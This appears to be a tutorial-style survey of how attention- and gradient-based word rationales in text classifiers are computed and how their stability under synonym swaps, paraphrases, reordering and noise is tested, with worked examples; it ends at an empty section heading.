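# Stability of attention-based and gradient-based rationales in text classifiers when the input is changed

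## How attention and gradients are turned into rationales

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly off their millions of parameters. Researchers therefore compute a rationale, which is either a score for every word or a short list of the highest-scoring words, and offer it as the reason for the decision. The scores often come from the network's attention weights or the gradient of its output, both of which are quick to compute. A rationale is stable if it stays much the same when someone rewords the text without changing the predicted class.

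Many rationales are not stable in this sense. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, show a review that calls a film "forgettable horror" and then credits it with a "highly satisfying quotient of friday-night excitement and milla power". They replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier chose the same class with the same confidence, but the words that its rationale marked as most important were different:

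| Version | Words marked as most important |
|---|---|
| Original | forgettable, horror, gory, satisfying, quotient, of, friday, excitement, power |
| Two words replaced | highly, satisfying, of, arousal, and, milla |

The marked words include both evidence for the predicted class and evidence against it. "Forgettable", "horror" and "gory" were no longer marked, although nobody had changed them. The correlation between the two lists of word scores was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together and 0 that they have no linear relation. The example is debatable because few reviewers would write "friday-night arousal", and choosing fair substitutes is a separate problem.

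### From a text to a class score

The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and, in many models, pieces of rarer words. Each token gets an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. The rest of the network computes one score per class from the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Below, $s$ is the score of the predicted class.

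Most experiments on stability use transformers, networks built from a stack of attention layers. The usual example is BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to classification by further training. It puts a special classification token in front of the text and bases its decision on that token's vector after the last layer.

### What an attention layer computes

The simplest case is an older kind of network, the LSTM, which processes words in order and keeps a running memory, with a single attention layer on top. The network has a vector $h_i$ for each word and computes a relevance score $z_i$ from it. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

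$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer outputs the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, which the classifier uses to compute the class scores. The weights themselves serve as the rationale.

The vector $h_i$ combines information from the word and its neighbours because of the running memory. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a word in such a network can also affect the output through the memory, so attention alone does not fully capture the word's influence. Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention counts as an explanation at all.

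In a transformer every token gets its own set of weights. The layer multiplies the tokens' current vectors by learned matrices to obtain queries $Q$ and keys $K$, and then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the shares with which the layer mixes all the tokens into token $i$'s new vector. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and joins the results. It then adds the previous layer's vectors back in through a skip connection, a step that *Contrast-CAT* (2025) writes out in full. The BERT models that Ivankay and colleagues tested have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single review produces 144 attention matrices. None of them is a list of word scores.

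### Getting one score per word from many heads

To turn attention into a rationale, one must choose how to combine the heads, how to combine the layers, and which numbers to take from the resulting matrix. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) counted the options in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*. One can average the heads, multiply them, or pick a single one, and do the same with the layers. There are four common ways to read the final matrix. With $H$ heads and $M$ layers, this makes $(2+H) \times (2+M) \times 4$ possible rationales for the same text and prediction, or 784 for a model of BERT's size.

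The last step alone can change the answer. Take a final matrix for a two-word text:

| Row: token being updated | Classification token | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| dull | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the classification token's attention weights are 0.5 on "dull" and 0.3 on "film". In the first column, the attention weight on the classification token is 0.6 from "dull" and 0.1 from "film". Both rank "dull" above "film". But averaging each word's column gives 0.27 for "dull" and 0.43 for "film", and taking the column maximum gives 0.5 and 0.7, so both of these methods rank "film" higher.

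Methods differ in which layers they use and how they combine heads. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) uses the attention from the classification token in BERT's last layer, averaged over heads. The method in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a defence against tampered models, averages attention over all heads and layers and sums the attention each token receives. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) compares the average over heads with the maximum, and notes that heads often concentrate on different parts of a document. Averaging dilutes the weight of a word that only one head weights heavily, which taking the maximum would preserve.

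After several rounds of mixing, position $i$ in a late layer represents a blend of words, but all of these recipes treat it as if it still represented word $i$. Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to account for this. It adds extra weight to each attention matrix to represent the skip connection, then multiplies the matrices layer by layer to estimate how much of each original word has reached the classification token. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) uses rollout for its transformer for this reason. Rollout is still an approximation, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that "influence" in a rollout means propagation through the attention weights, which can differ from what the model's internal vectors do.

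A transformer can yield many attention rationales, depending on how its attention weights are combined, and a stability result applies to the combination the experimenter chose. That combination must stay the same throughout a test. Mylonas and colleagues propose choosing the best-scoring combination separately for each text, which may be sensible for explaining a single decision. In a stability test, however, the original and reworded texts could then get different combinations, which alone would change the rationale.

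Attention weights come from a softmax, which never produces a negative number, so an attention rationale cannot mark a word as evidence against the predicted class. Mylonas and colleagues also try leaving out the softmax, which allows negative values. At least some versions of gradient-based rationales do not have this limitation.

### Three scores from gradients

The gradient $\partial s / \partial e_i$ is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of word $i$'s embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes as that coordinate moves by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all words at once. To turn each vector into a single number, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, use two standard formulas:

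$$\text{gradient norm}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input}_i = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top} e_i$$

The gradient norm is the length of the vector and is never negative. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, so it can come out negative. (Names are loose here: Ivankay and colleagues add up the absolute values of the entries instead of taking the length, and call the result a saliency map.)

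A toy model shows the arithmetic. Let a text have two words with embeddings $u = (u_1, u_2)$ and $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and let the score for "positive" be

$$s = u_1 v_1 + 2u_2$$

Suppose the score of a two-word text is $u_1 v_1 + 2u_2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors for the first and second words. The gradient is $(v_1, 2)$ for the first word and $(u_1, 0)$ for the second. For the text "superb film", with $u = (3, 0.5)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the score is $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$. The gradient for "superb" is $(1, 2)$, with length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the gradient for "film" is $(3, 0)$, with length 3, so gradient norm ranks "film" as more important. Gradient times input ranks "superb" higher, with $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$ for "superb" and $3 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 3$ for "film".

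If we replace "superb" with "splendid", whose embedding is $(2, 1)$, the score is still $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. The gradient for "film" shrinks to $(2, 0)$ because it depends on the other word, so "film" drops to second place by gradient norm. The ranking by gradient times input stays the same. As in the film review, one of the two rationales changes its top word even though "film" and the output are unchanged.

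| Method | superb | film | splendid | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.24 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method in the last row to fix a fault in plain gradients. Their example is a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient norm and gradient times input both give the variable no importance, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

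Integrated Gradients avoids the flat spot by starting from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for "nothing there", and averaging the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. It multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For word $i$, summing over the coordinates $k$ of its embedding:

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_k (e_{ik} - b_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)}{\partial e_{ik}} \, d\alpha$$

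In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the variable gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. More generally, the word scores add up to the difference between the class scores for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness. In the table above, the Integrated Gradients scores sum to 4 for both texts, while the gradient-times-input scores sum to 7 and 6.

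In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that with a single step and an all-zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input.

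Integrated Gradients requires a choice of baseline, which can greatly change the result. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each variable gets ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but from (1, 0) the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct for their baselines. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros, while admitting that no real text corresponds to them. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, instead used the embedding of the padding token, which models use to fill up short texts. Integrated Gradients scores from different papers can therefore measure somewhat different things.

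### From scores to a top-k rationale

People rarely want a score for every word, so the rationale is usually the $k$ highest-scoring words. With $k = 1$, the gradient-norm rationale for the toy text is "film" before the swap and "splendid" after it.

If the model splits a rare word into pieces, the pieces' scores must first be combined into one. Sinha and colleagues tried averaging them but preferred to keep the score with the largest absolute value, because scores with opposite signs cancel in an average. When scores are signed, the rationale can keep either the words with the highest scores or those with the largest absolute values. A strongly negative word is included only under the second rule.

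The third detail is the choice of $k$. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in each of the seven datasets in *ERASER*, a benchmark in which people have marked the evidence for each label. This is reasonable, but any cutoff is abrupt, and measures of stability have to account for two effects. If the words in places $k$ and $k+1$ have scores of 0.21 and 0.20, a trivial change in the scores can swap them, while large changes among the words above the cutoff leave the selection unchanged.

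### Stable, faithful, plausible

Stability is how little a rationale changes under a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input that swaps in a synonym, paraphrases the text, reorders the words or adds noise to the embeddings. Average-case stability concerns ordinary perturbations, while worst-case stability concerns the most damaging one a search can find. The film review at the start came from such a search.

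Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two further properties that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately a rationale reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale. If the rationale is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

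A stable rationale is not necessarily faithful. A rule that always marks the first three words of a text would survive almost any synonym swap, but it would reveal nothing about the model. The reverse inference, that an unstable rationale is unfaithful, rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much of the literature, namely that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different rationales for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, do not accept this assumption, because similar predictions can come from different reasoning. The toy model supports their view. Replacing "superb" with "splendid" lowered the score's sensitivity to "film", and the gradient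 norm correctly reflected the change.

Testing faithfulness therefore takes a separate measurement. The two most common ones come from DeYoung and colleagues, who remove words and record what happens to the model's probability for the predicted class. Write $m(x)$ for that probability on the full text $x$ and $r$ for the words in the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

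Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without the rationale's words the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed those words. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better, since it means the words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full review.

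DeYoung and colleagues report both measures for film reviews, averaged over rationales of five sizes from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens. The classifier was BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer on top. The last column is a score for agreement with the words that people marked, a measure of plausibility:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
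|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention and gradients both clearly beat random scores, and the gap between them is small. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets. On film reviews, attention agreed better with people and did slightly better on sufficiency. However, as Yin and colleagues point out, a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in probability may partly reflect the broken text.

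### Why it matters whether a rationale holds still

A user who acts on a rationale treats it as information about the case at hand. A lender may tell an applicant which words in the file counted against them, and Atanasova and colleagues point to medical diagnosis, criminal sentencing and a European legal right to an explanation. If an equivalent wording would have produced a different list, the applicant has learned about the wording and perhaps little about the decision. The problem is more serious for an auditor, because someone who wants to hide a classifier's reliance on a nationality, for example, could look for phrasings that keep the decision but push the word for that nationality out of the top $k$.

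Researchers first demonstrated the effect on images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) called an interpretation fragile if an image can be changed so that it looks the same to a person and keeps its label, but gets a substantially different interpretation. They gave the example of a doctor who uses the highlighted region of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. When they shifted every pixel's value up or down at random by a small fixed amount, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Shifts computed to change the interpretation were far more effective, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. In their view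 the fragility lies in the network, since a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each of the two images.

Sinha et al. and Ivankay et al. applied the idea to text. A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, but any reader can spot a replaced word. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that this makes robustness hard to measure in language. The test also depends on the new text meaning the same as the old one.

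## Choosing and checking the changed inputs

If a change to a text alters its meaning, a different rationale may be exactly right, and comparing the two rationales shows nothing about stability. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, give a small example. A classifier was 99% confident that "press the delete key" was negative. Two search methods each replaced one word:

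| Text | Confidence in "negative" | Similarity to the original text | Correlation with the original rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| press the delete key | 0.99 | | |
| hit the delete key | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.05 |
| newspaper the delete key | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

"Newspaper" comes from the method in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, which takes substitutes from a separate set of synonym embeddings without looking at the sentence. "Press" can mean newspapers, but not here. The result is not a sentence, and nobody should expect a rationale to survive it. "Hit" is a word that a person might well have typed. It also changed the rationale more, so bad substitutes cannot explain all of the instability that researchers report. (The text has only five tokens, counting the full stop, so the exact correlations mean little.)

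### Replacing single words

Synonym replacement tests whether a rationale depends on a word's meaning or on the particular word. It keeps the order of the text, so most words have an obvious counterpart. A good rationale should highlight the corresponding words and give the substitute about the same score as the word it replaced. Some change in scores is reasonable because few synonyms are exact. "Terrific acting" is stronger praise than "fine acting", so a higher score for "terrific" would be correct.

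Finding suitable synonyms is difficult. WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, is a common source, but many methods pool the synonyms of all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it", where "commend" fits but "urge" and "advocate" belong to another sense of "recommend". They examined 26,600 replacements that one WordNet-based method had made in news articles and found that only 20.2% matched the sense in the text, while 75.4% came from a different sense. Those replacements came from successful attempts to change a classifier's label, and such a search may favour bad synonyms, so a random draw from WordNet could match the sense more often.

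Another approach treats a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms, as *S-GBT* (2026) still does. Ordinary embeddings place "good" near "bad" because the two occur in similar contexts, so researchers often use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to push antonyms apart.

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues instead use a masked language model, a model trained to fill gaps in text. They hide a word and take the model's 15 best guesses. The guesses suit the sentence, which is how the method arrives at "hit". But the model cannot see the hidden word and has no reason to preserve its meaning: "the acting was ___" accepts "awful" as readily as "superb". In one of their sports headlines, "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", although Ben Roethlisberger played for the Steelers. The method also hides several words at once to save time, which leaves the model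 with even less of the original. One can leave the word visible and take the model's other suggestions for that position, but this helps less than one might hope. Chiang and Lee sorted the top 30 candidates from each source, and on average found:

| Source of candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
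| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

This standard is harsh, because a word can suit a sentence without WordNet listing it as a synonym. Human judges also didn't rate the last column. Still, the candidates from any of these sources need heavy filtering.

In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) choose substitute words using HowNet, a database that breaks words into small units of meaning. HowNet describes "writer" by the units *human*, *compile* and *literature*, which "author" and "poet" share. "Author" is a good substitute for "writer", but "poet" has a narrower meaning. In one of their film reviews, a substitution changed "soccer action" to "soccer behavior".

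The experimenter must also decide which words to replace. Yin and colleagues start with the words that the rationale ranks highest. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, leave the top-ranked words alone, because replacing them naturally changes the explanation. In a patient's description of a skin rash, they replace "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". This test is cleaner because the changed text still contains every word in the original rationale. But it cannot show whether "splendid" would rank as high as the "superb" it replaced, so it makes sense to run both tests and report them separately.

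### Rewriting and reordering sentences

A whole-sentence paraphrase can change both the vocabulary and the grammar, as when "the acting is superb" becomes "the cast gives superb performances". A good rationale should still highlight the phrases that carry the same content, even where one word has become three.

Yang and colleagues exclude paraphrases, explaining in a footnote that their explanation methods score every token and that a paraphrase would modify too many parts of the input at once. This is reasonable for their experiment, because they count how many positions change rank and how many of the top five words survive, and neither count means much when the words do not line up. Replacing a single word also makes it clear which edit changed the explanation. But people who reword a text rarely change one word at a time, so results from single swaps may not carry over to their edits.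 A claim about rewording in general needs tests on paraphrases too, and matching words between the two versions can partly solve the problem of comparing them.

The label "paraphrase" also needs checking. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) create their paraphrase condition with WordNet-based changes, which makes it closer to synonym replacement.

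Language models can now write fluent paraphrases in bulk. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), one model paraphrased descriptions of what parts of a neural network respond to, and another scored the results. The paper warns that the scores may look too stable because the two models share biases. The same could happen if a language model rewrites reviews for a classifier built on a similar model, since it may tend to produce wordings that both models treat alike. Including some paraphrases written by people would help detect this.

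Reordering a sentence can also keep its meaning. "Although the plot is thin, the acting is superb" can become "The acting is superb, although the plot is thin". Only the positions of the words differ, so the pair tests whether the rationale depends on position. The rule that always marks the first three words fails this test. Turning an active sentence into a passive one is a slightly less controlled change. "The director ruined the script" becomes "The script was ruined by the director", which adds two words and shifts the emphasis, but "ruined" should still rank near the top.

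Random shuffling is a different kind of test, because a shuffled sentence has no clear meaning to preserve. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) splits a sentence at the spaces, shuffles single words, pairs or triples, and leaves the final punctuation in place. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), which studies a model that matches text to images, shuffles lists of keywords but not full sentences, because shuffling would break their grammar.

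Shuffling an input's words can show whether a classifier uses word order. If the classifier just adds up evidence from separate words, each word's score in the rationale should stay the same after shuffling. If it uses order, the scores may properly change. For example, "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" contain the same three words but have opposite meanings. "Bad" is the clear evidence for a negative prediction in the first phrase, while "good" is the clear evidence for a positive prediction in the second, where "not" reverses "bad". A classifier that labels both correctly will change its prediction, so the pair does not belong in a stability test, but it is a useful control. If the word scores are identical for both phrases, either the classifier ignores order or the attribution method misses its effect.

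Pham and colleagues also swap two nouns, which keeps the grammar but usually changes the meaning. Their example turns a question about smoking marijuana and lung cancer into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

Whether word order matters depends on the task. Pham and colleagues found that in five of six tasks, classifiers mostly gave the same labels after the words were shuffled. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) show in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that various other language tasks do require word order. They also found that language models trained on shuffled text still held information about the original order, partly because earlier researchers had shuffled the words before splitting them into pieces, which kept the pieces of each word together. Reports of shuffling tests should therefore state whether the shuffling happened before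 or after the words were split.

### Typing errors and noise in the embeddings

People read through typing errors with little trouble, and *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes a testing tool, sets the same standard for models. Typing errors test a classifier's tolerance of misspellings as much as its rationale. If the classifier still recognises a misspelled word, the rationale should stay on it. But often the classifier doesn't recognise the word. The tokenizer may split "supreb" into pieces that mean nothing to the model, and a rationale that then drops the word correctly reflects the model's failure to read it.

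Changing a single character can also turn one word into another, such as "fine" into "fire". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) discusses this problem for models that generate images from text. Rejecting any misspelling that appears in a dictionary removes most such cases. Automatic synonym replacement can do more harm than typing errors. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked student answers, and synonym replacement reduced its reliability the most. Two wrongly rejected answers showed that a swap can change the meaning or break the grammar.

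Embedding noise adds a small random vector to the embedding of each word. It tests how sharply the attention weights or gradients vary around the input. Every position keeps its word, so the scores are easy to compare. If the noise is much smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, a good rationale should barely change. However, the shifted embeddings do not correspond to any actual text, so a reader cannot judge whether the meaning is the same. A rationale that is stable under this noise may also still change when the text is reworded.

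### Checking the classifier's output

Almost every stability test requires the predicted label to stay the same. Yang and colleagues, for example, give a candidate a score of zero if it changes the label. This requirement is necessary but weak, because with two classes a text keeps its label even if the classifier's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.55. The change must have removed some of the evidence for the label or added evidence against it, and a good rationale should reflect that.

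Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the word scores add up to the class score for the input minus the class score for the baseline. Suppose the class score is the probability, and it is 0.50 for the baseline, 0.99 for the original input and 0.55 for the changed input. The word scores then add up to 0.49 before the change and 0.05 after it, so at least some of them must change, even if their ranking stays the same.

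Yin and colleagues use a stricter rule. The probability of the predicted class may change by at most 0.1 for BERT or 0.2 for a bidirectional LSTM, and at most four words may change. "Hit the delete key" passes. A news item about a computer chip from Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues fails because the classifier's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95, although the label stayed the same. Even this rule is loose when the probability is near 1. It allows a drop from 0.999 to 0.99, which cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1, so the class score before the softmax is worth recording as well.

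An unchanged output does not prove that the meaning is unchanged, so the text needs to be checked separately. In one pair that Yin and colleagues print, "a film well worth seeing" becomes "a films well worth staring". The probability changed by 0.00, and the rank correlation between the rationales was only 0.346. In another pair, "general motors" becomes "comprehensive motors" and "billion" becomes "trillion", again with a probability change of 0.00.

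### Checking the text

The usual automatic check uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector, and measures similarity by the angle between the two vectors. Chiang and Lee show that this check catches few changes in meaning. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When up to ten words were replaced with random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, and many methods set their threshold for acceptance at about 0.85 or lower. The similarity mainly reflects the fact that most of the words are the same.

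A higher similarity cutoff helps. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared automatic scores with human judgments and chose cutoffs of 0.98 for sentences and 0.9 for the embeddings of swapped words. But in the news item about the chip, the similarity was still 0.98 after "introduce a chip" became "launch a specification". The two papers may have used different encoders, and a cutoff that suits one encoder may not suit another.

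Chiang and Lee found that word embeddings tend to score other forms of the same word as more similar than true synonyms, so a stricter similarity cutoff leaves a higher proportion of swaps like "film" to "films".

Grammar checkers often miss errors in changed inputs. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, a free checker, found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. The tool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues filter their texts with LanguageTool and report no new grammatical errors, but the texts may still contain errors that the tool missed.

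Requiring replacements to have the same part of speech as the original word, as Burger and colleagues do, would stop "newspaper" from replacing the verb "press", but not "urge" from replacing "recommend", since both are verbs.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a language model finds a text, and a sharp rise often means clumsy wording. It should be compared with the perplexity of the original text, because normal values differ widely. In Burger and colleagues' experiments on BERT, the average perplexity of the unchanged texts was about 35 for long film reviews and 172 for very short texts about gender. Their replacements roughly doubled these averages, to 68 and 369, although the average sentence similarity was 0.89. Perplexity does not measure whether the meaning is preserved, so it can miss a change of meaning in a fluent phrase such as "Ben vs. the steelers".

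The remaining check is to ask human readers, and the wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how similar two texts are, because people call sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. They ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. Two well-known synonym methods scored 3.28 and 2.70. With stricter cutoffs and the grammar check, one of them reached about 4, but its success rate at changing the classifier's label fell from over 80% to under 20%. Attacks on rationales may not weaken as much, but the drop is a good reason to be careful with results from loosely checked texts.

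Making more replacements changes the meaning more. Yang and colleagues asked four postgraduates to rate similarity of meaning from 1 to 3. For BERT on single-sentence film reviews, with gradient times input as the rationale, the average rating fell from 2.73 after one replacement to 2.12 after three. They conclude that the meaning was preserved, which is fair for one replacement but overstated for three.

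Human readers should also label the class of the changed text. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of ordinary examples and for 71% of examples that a search had picked as vulnerable. A swap can also change the correct class while keeping the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this.

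### Building a test set

1. Decide what the test should show and choose the perturbation to match. Report each kind separately.
2. Select texts that the classifier gets right, and record the label, the probability and the class score before the softmax.
3. Write or generate several changed versions of each text. Limit the number of replacements: Burger and colleagues allow a tenth of the distinct words, with a minimum allowance of three for short texts.
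4. Discard versions that fail on word sense, part of speech, grammar, sentence similarity or the rise in perplexity. Also discard substitutes that already occur elsewhere in the text, since they make it harder to match words later.
5. Ask people, who have not seen the rationales, whether the meaning is the same and which class the new text belongs to. If there are too many texts, check a random sample and publish the failure rate.
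6. Keep the pairs whose label is the same and whose probability has moved by no more than a threshold chosen in advance. Report how many pairs each check removed.
7. Add a separate set of control pairs, such as "not good, bad" and "not bad, good", for which the rationale may properly change.
8. For an average-case test, fix the set before computing any rationales. A worst-case search has to apply the automatic checks to every candidate as it goes, and people should then read the texts it selects.

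## Matching words and scoring the change in a rationale

Each pair of texts in the test set yields two lists of word scores. To compare them, the experimenter must match the words of the changed text to those of the original and choose a formula that turns the two lists into one number. Either choice can make the same rationale look stable or unstable.

### Which word corresponds to which

After a synonym swap, the substitute corresponds to the word it replaced, and every other word corresponds to itself. This is obvious to a reader, but a program that looks for identical words will treat the substitute as a new word. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) prints word scores for a patient's description of heartburn, before and after a rewording that turned "vomit" into "puked". The scores come from LIME, a method that deletes random words from a text many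 times and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The four highest were:

| Rank | Original | Score | Reworded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |

"Puked" has the same rank in the reworded text as "vomit" had in the original, and almost the same score. If the two count as a match, two of the original top three words are still in the top three after the rewording, and the top four are the same words in both versions. If they don't count as a match, only one of the original top three is still in the top three.

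Matching by position also works for single-word swaps, as long as the experimenter first merges the pieces of split words. If the tokenizer keeps "horrible" whole but splits its substitute in two, every later piece shifts by one place, and matching the unmerged pieces by position would compare each later word with its neighbour.

A reordered text contains the same words as the original, so each word can be matched to itself, but repeated words are ambiguous. A program that reorders texts should save where it put each word. If a person did the reordering, one can add up the scores of all copies of a word in each text. LIME already gives all copies a single score, which is a problem when replacing a word creates a new copy of another. In a hate-speech example from Burger and colleagues, "thinking" replaced "think" in a text that already contained "thinking", and the word rose from fifth place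 to first.

Paraphrases need an alignment tool, a program that links words with the same meaning in two sentences. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, worked this out for translations, which they treat as naturally occurring rewordings. They gave a multilingual classifier the same text in English and in another language, computed word scores for both, and linked the words with a tool called awesome-align. Each English word $i$ then receives the summed scores of the foreign words $j$ linked to it:

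$$\tilde b_i = \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} b_j$$

For example, "8pm" receives the sum of the scores of "20" and "Uhr". They compare these sums with the scores from the English text. *X-PARADE* (2023), which looks for differences in content between paragraphs in different languages, uses the same rule. The rule can also be applied to two English sentences.

The sum overcounts when one new word replaces several old ones. If "bad" replaces "not good", both "not" and "good" receive the full score of "bad", so that score counts twice. It is better to treat "not good" as one unit and compare its total with the score of "bad". Attention weights and Integrated Gradients scores are parts of a total, so the sum for a phrase is its share of that total. Gradient norms are not parts of a total, and adding them makes a two-word phrase look more important than a one-word phrase simply because it has more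 words. For gradient norms, it is safer to use the largest score in the phrase, or among the pieces of a split word.

Some words have no counterpart in the other version of the text, such as "was" and "by" when "The director ruined the script" becomes "The script was ruined by the director". If the experimenter drops them, a rationale that has moved a third of its attention weight onto "was" can look stable. Giving each unmatched word an imaginary counterpart with a score of zero keeps the shift in the comparison. Tokens that the model adds, such as the classification token, match in every pair and can hold a lot of attention, so the experimenter should leave them out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

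Alignment errors can lower the measured correlation between rationales, just as instability does. Averaged over all their attribution methods, Zaman and Belinkov found correlations between 0.36 and 0.41 for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, but only 0.14 for Thai. They attribute the gap to the models' poor representation of Thai, though worse alignments may also have contributed. Checking a sample of alignment links by hand would help separate the two causes.

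### The Explanation Stability Score

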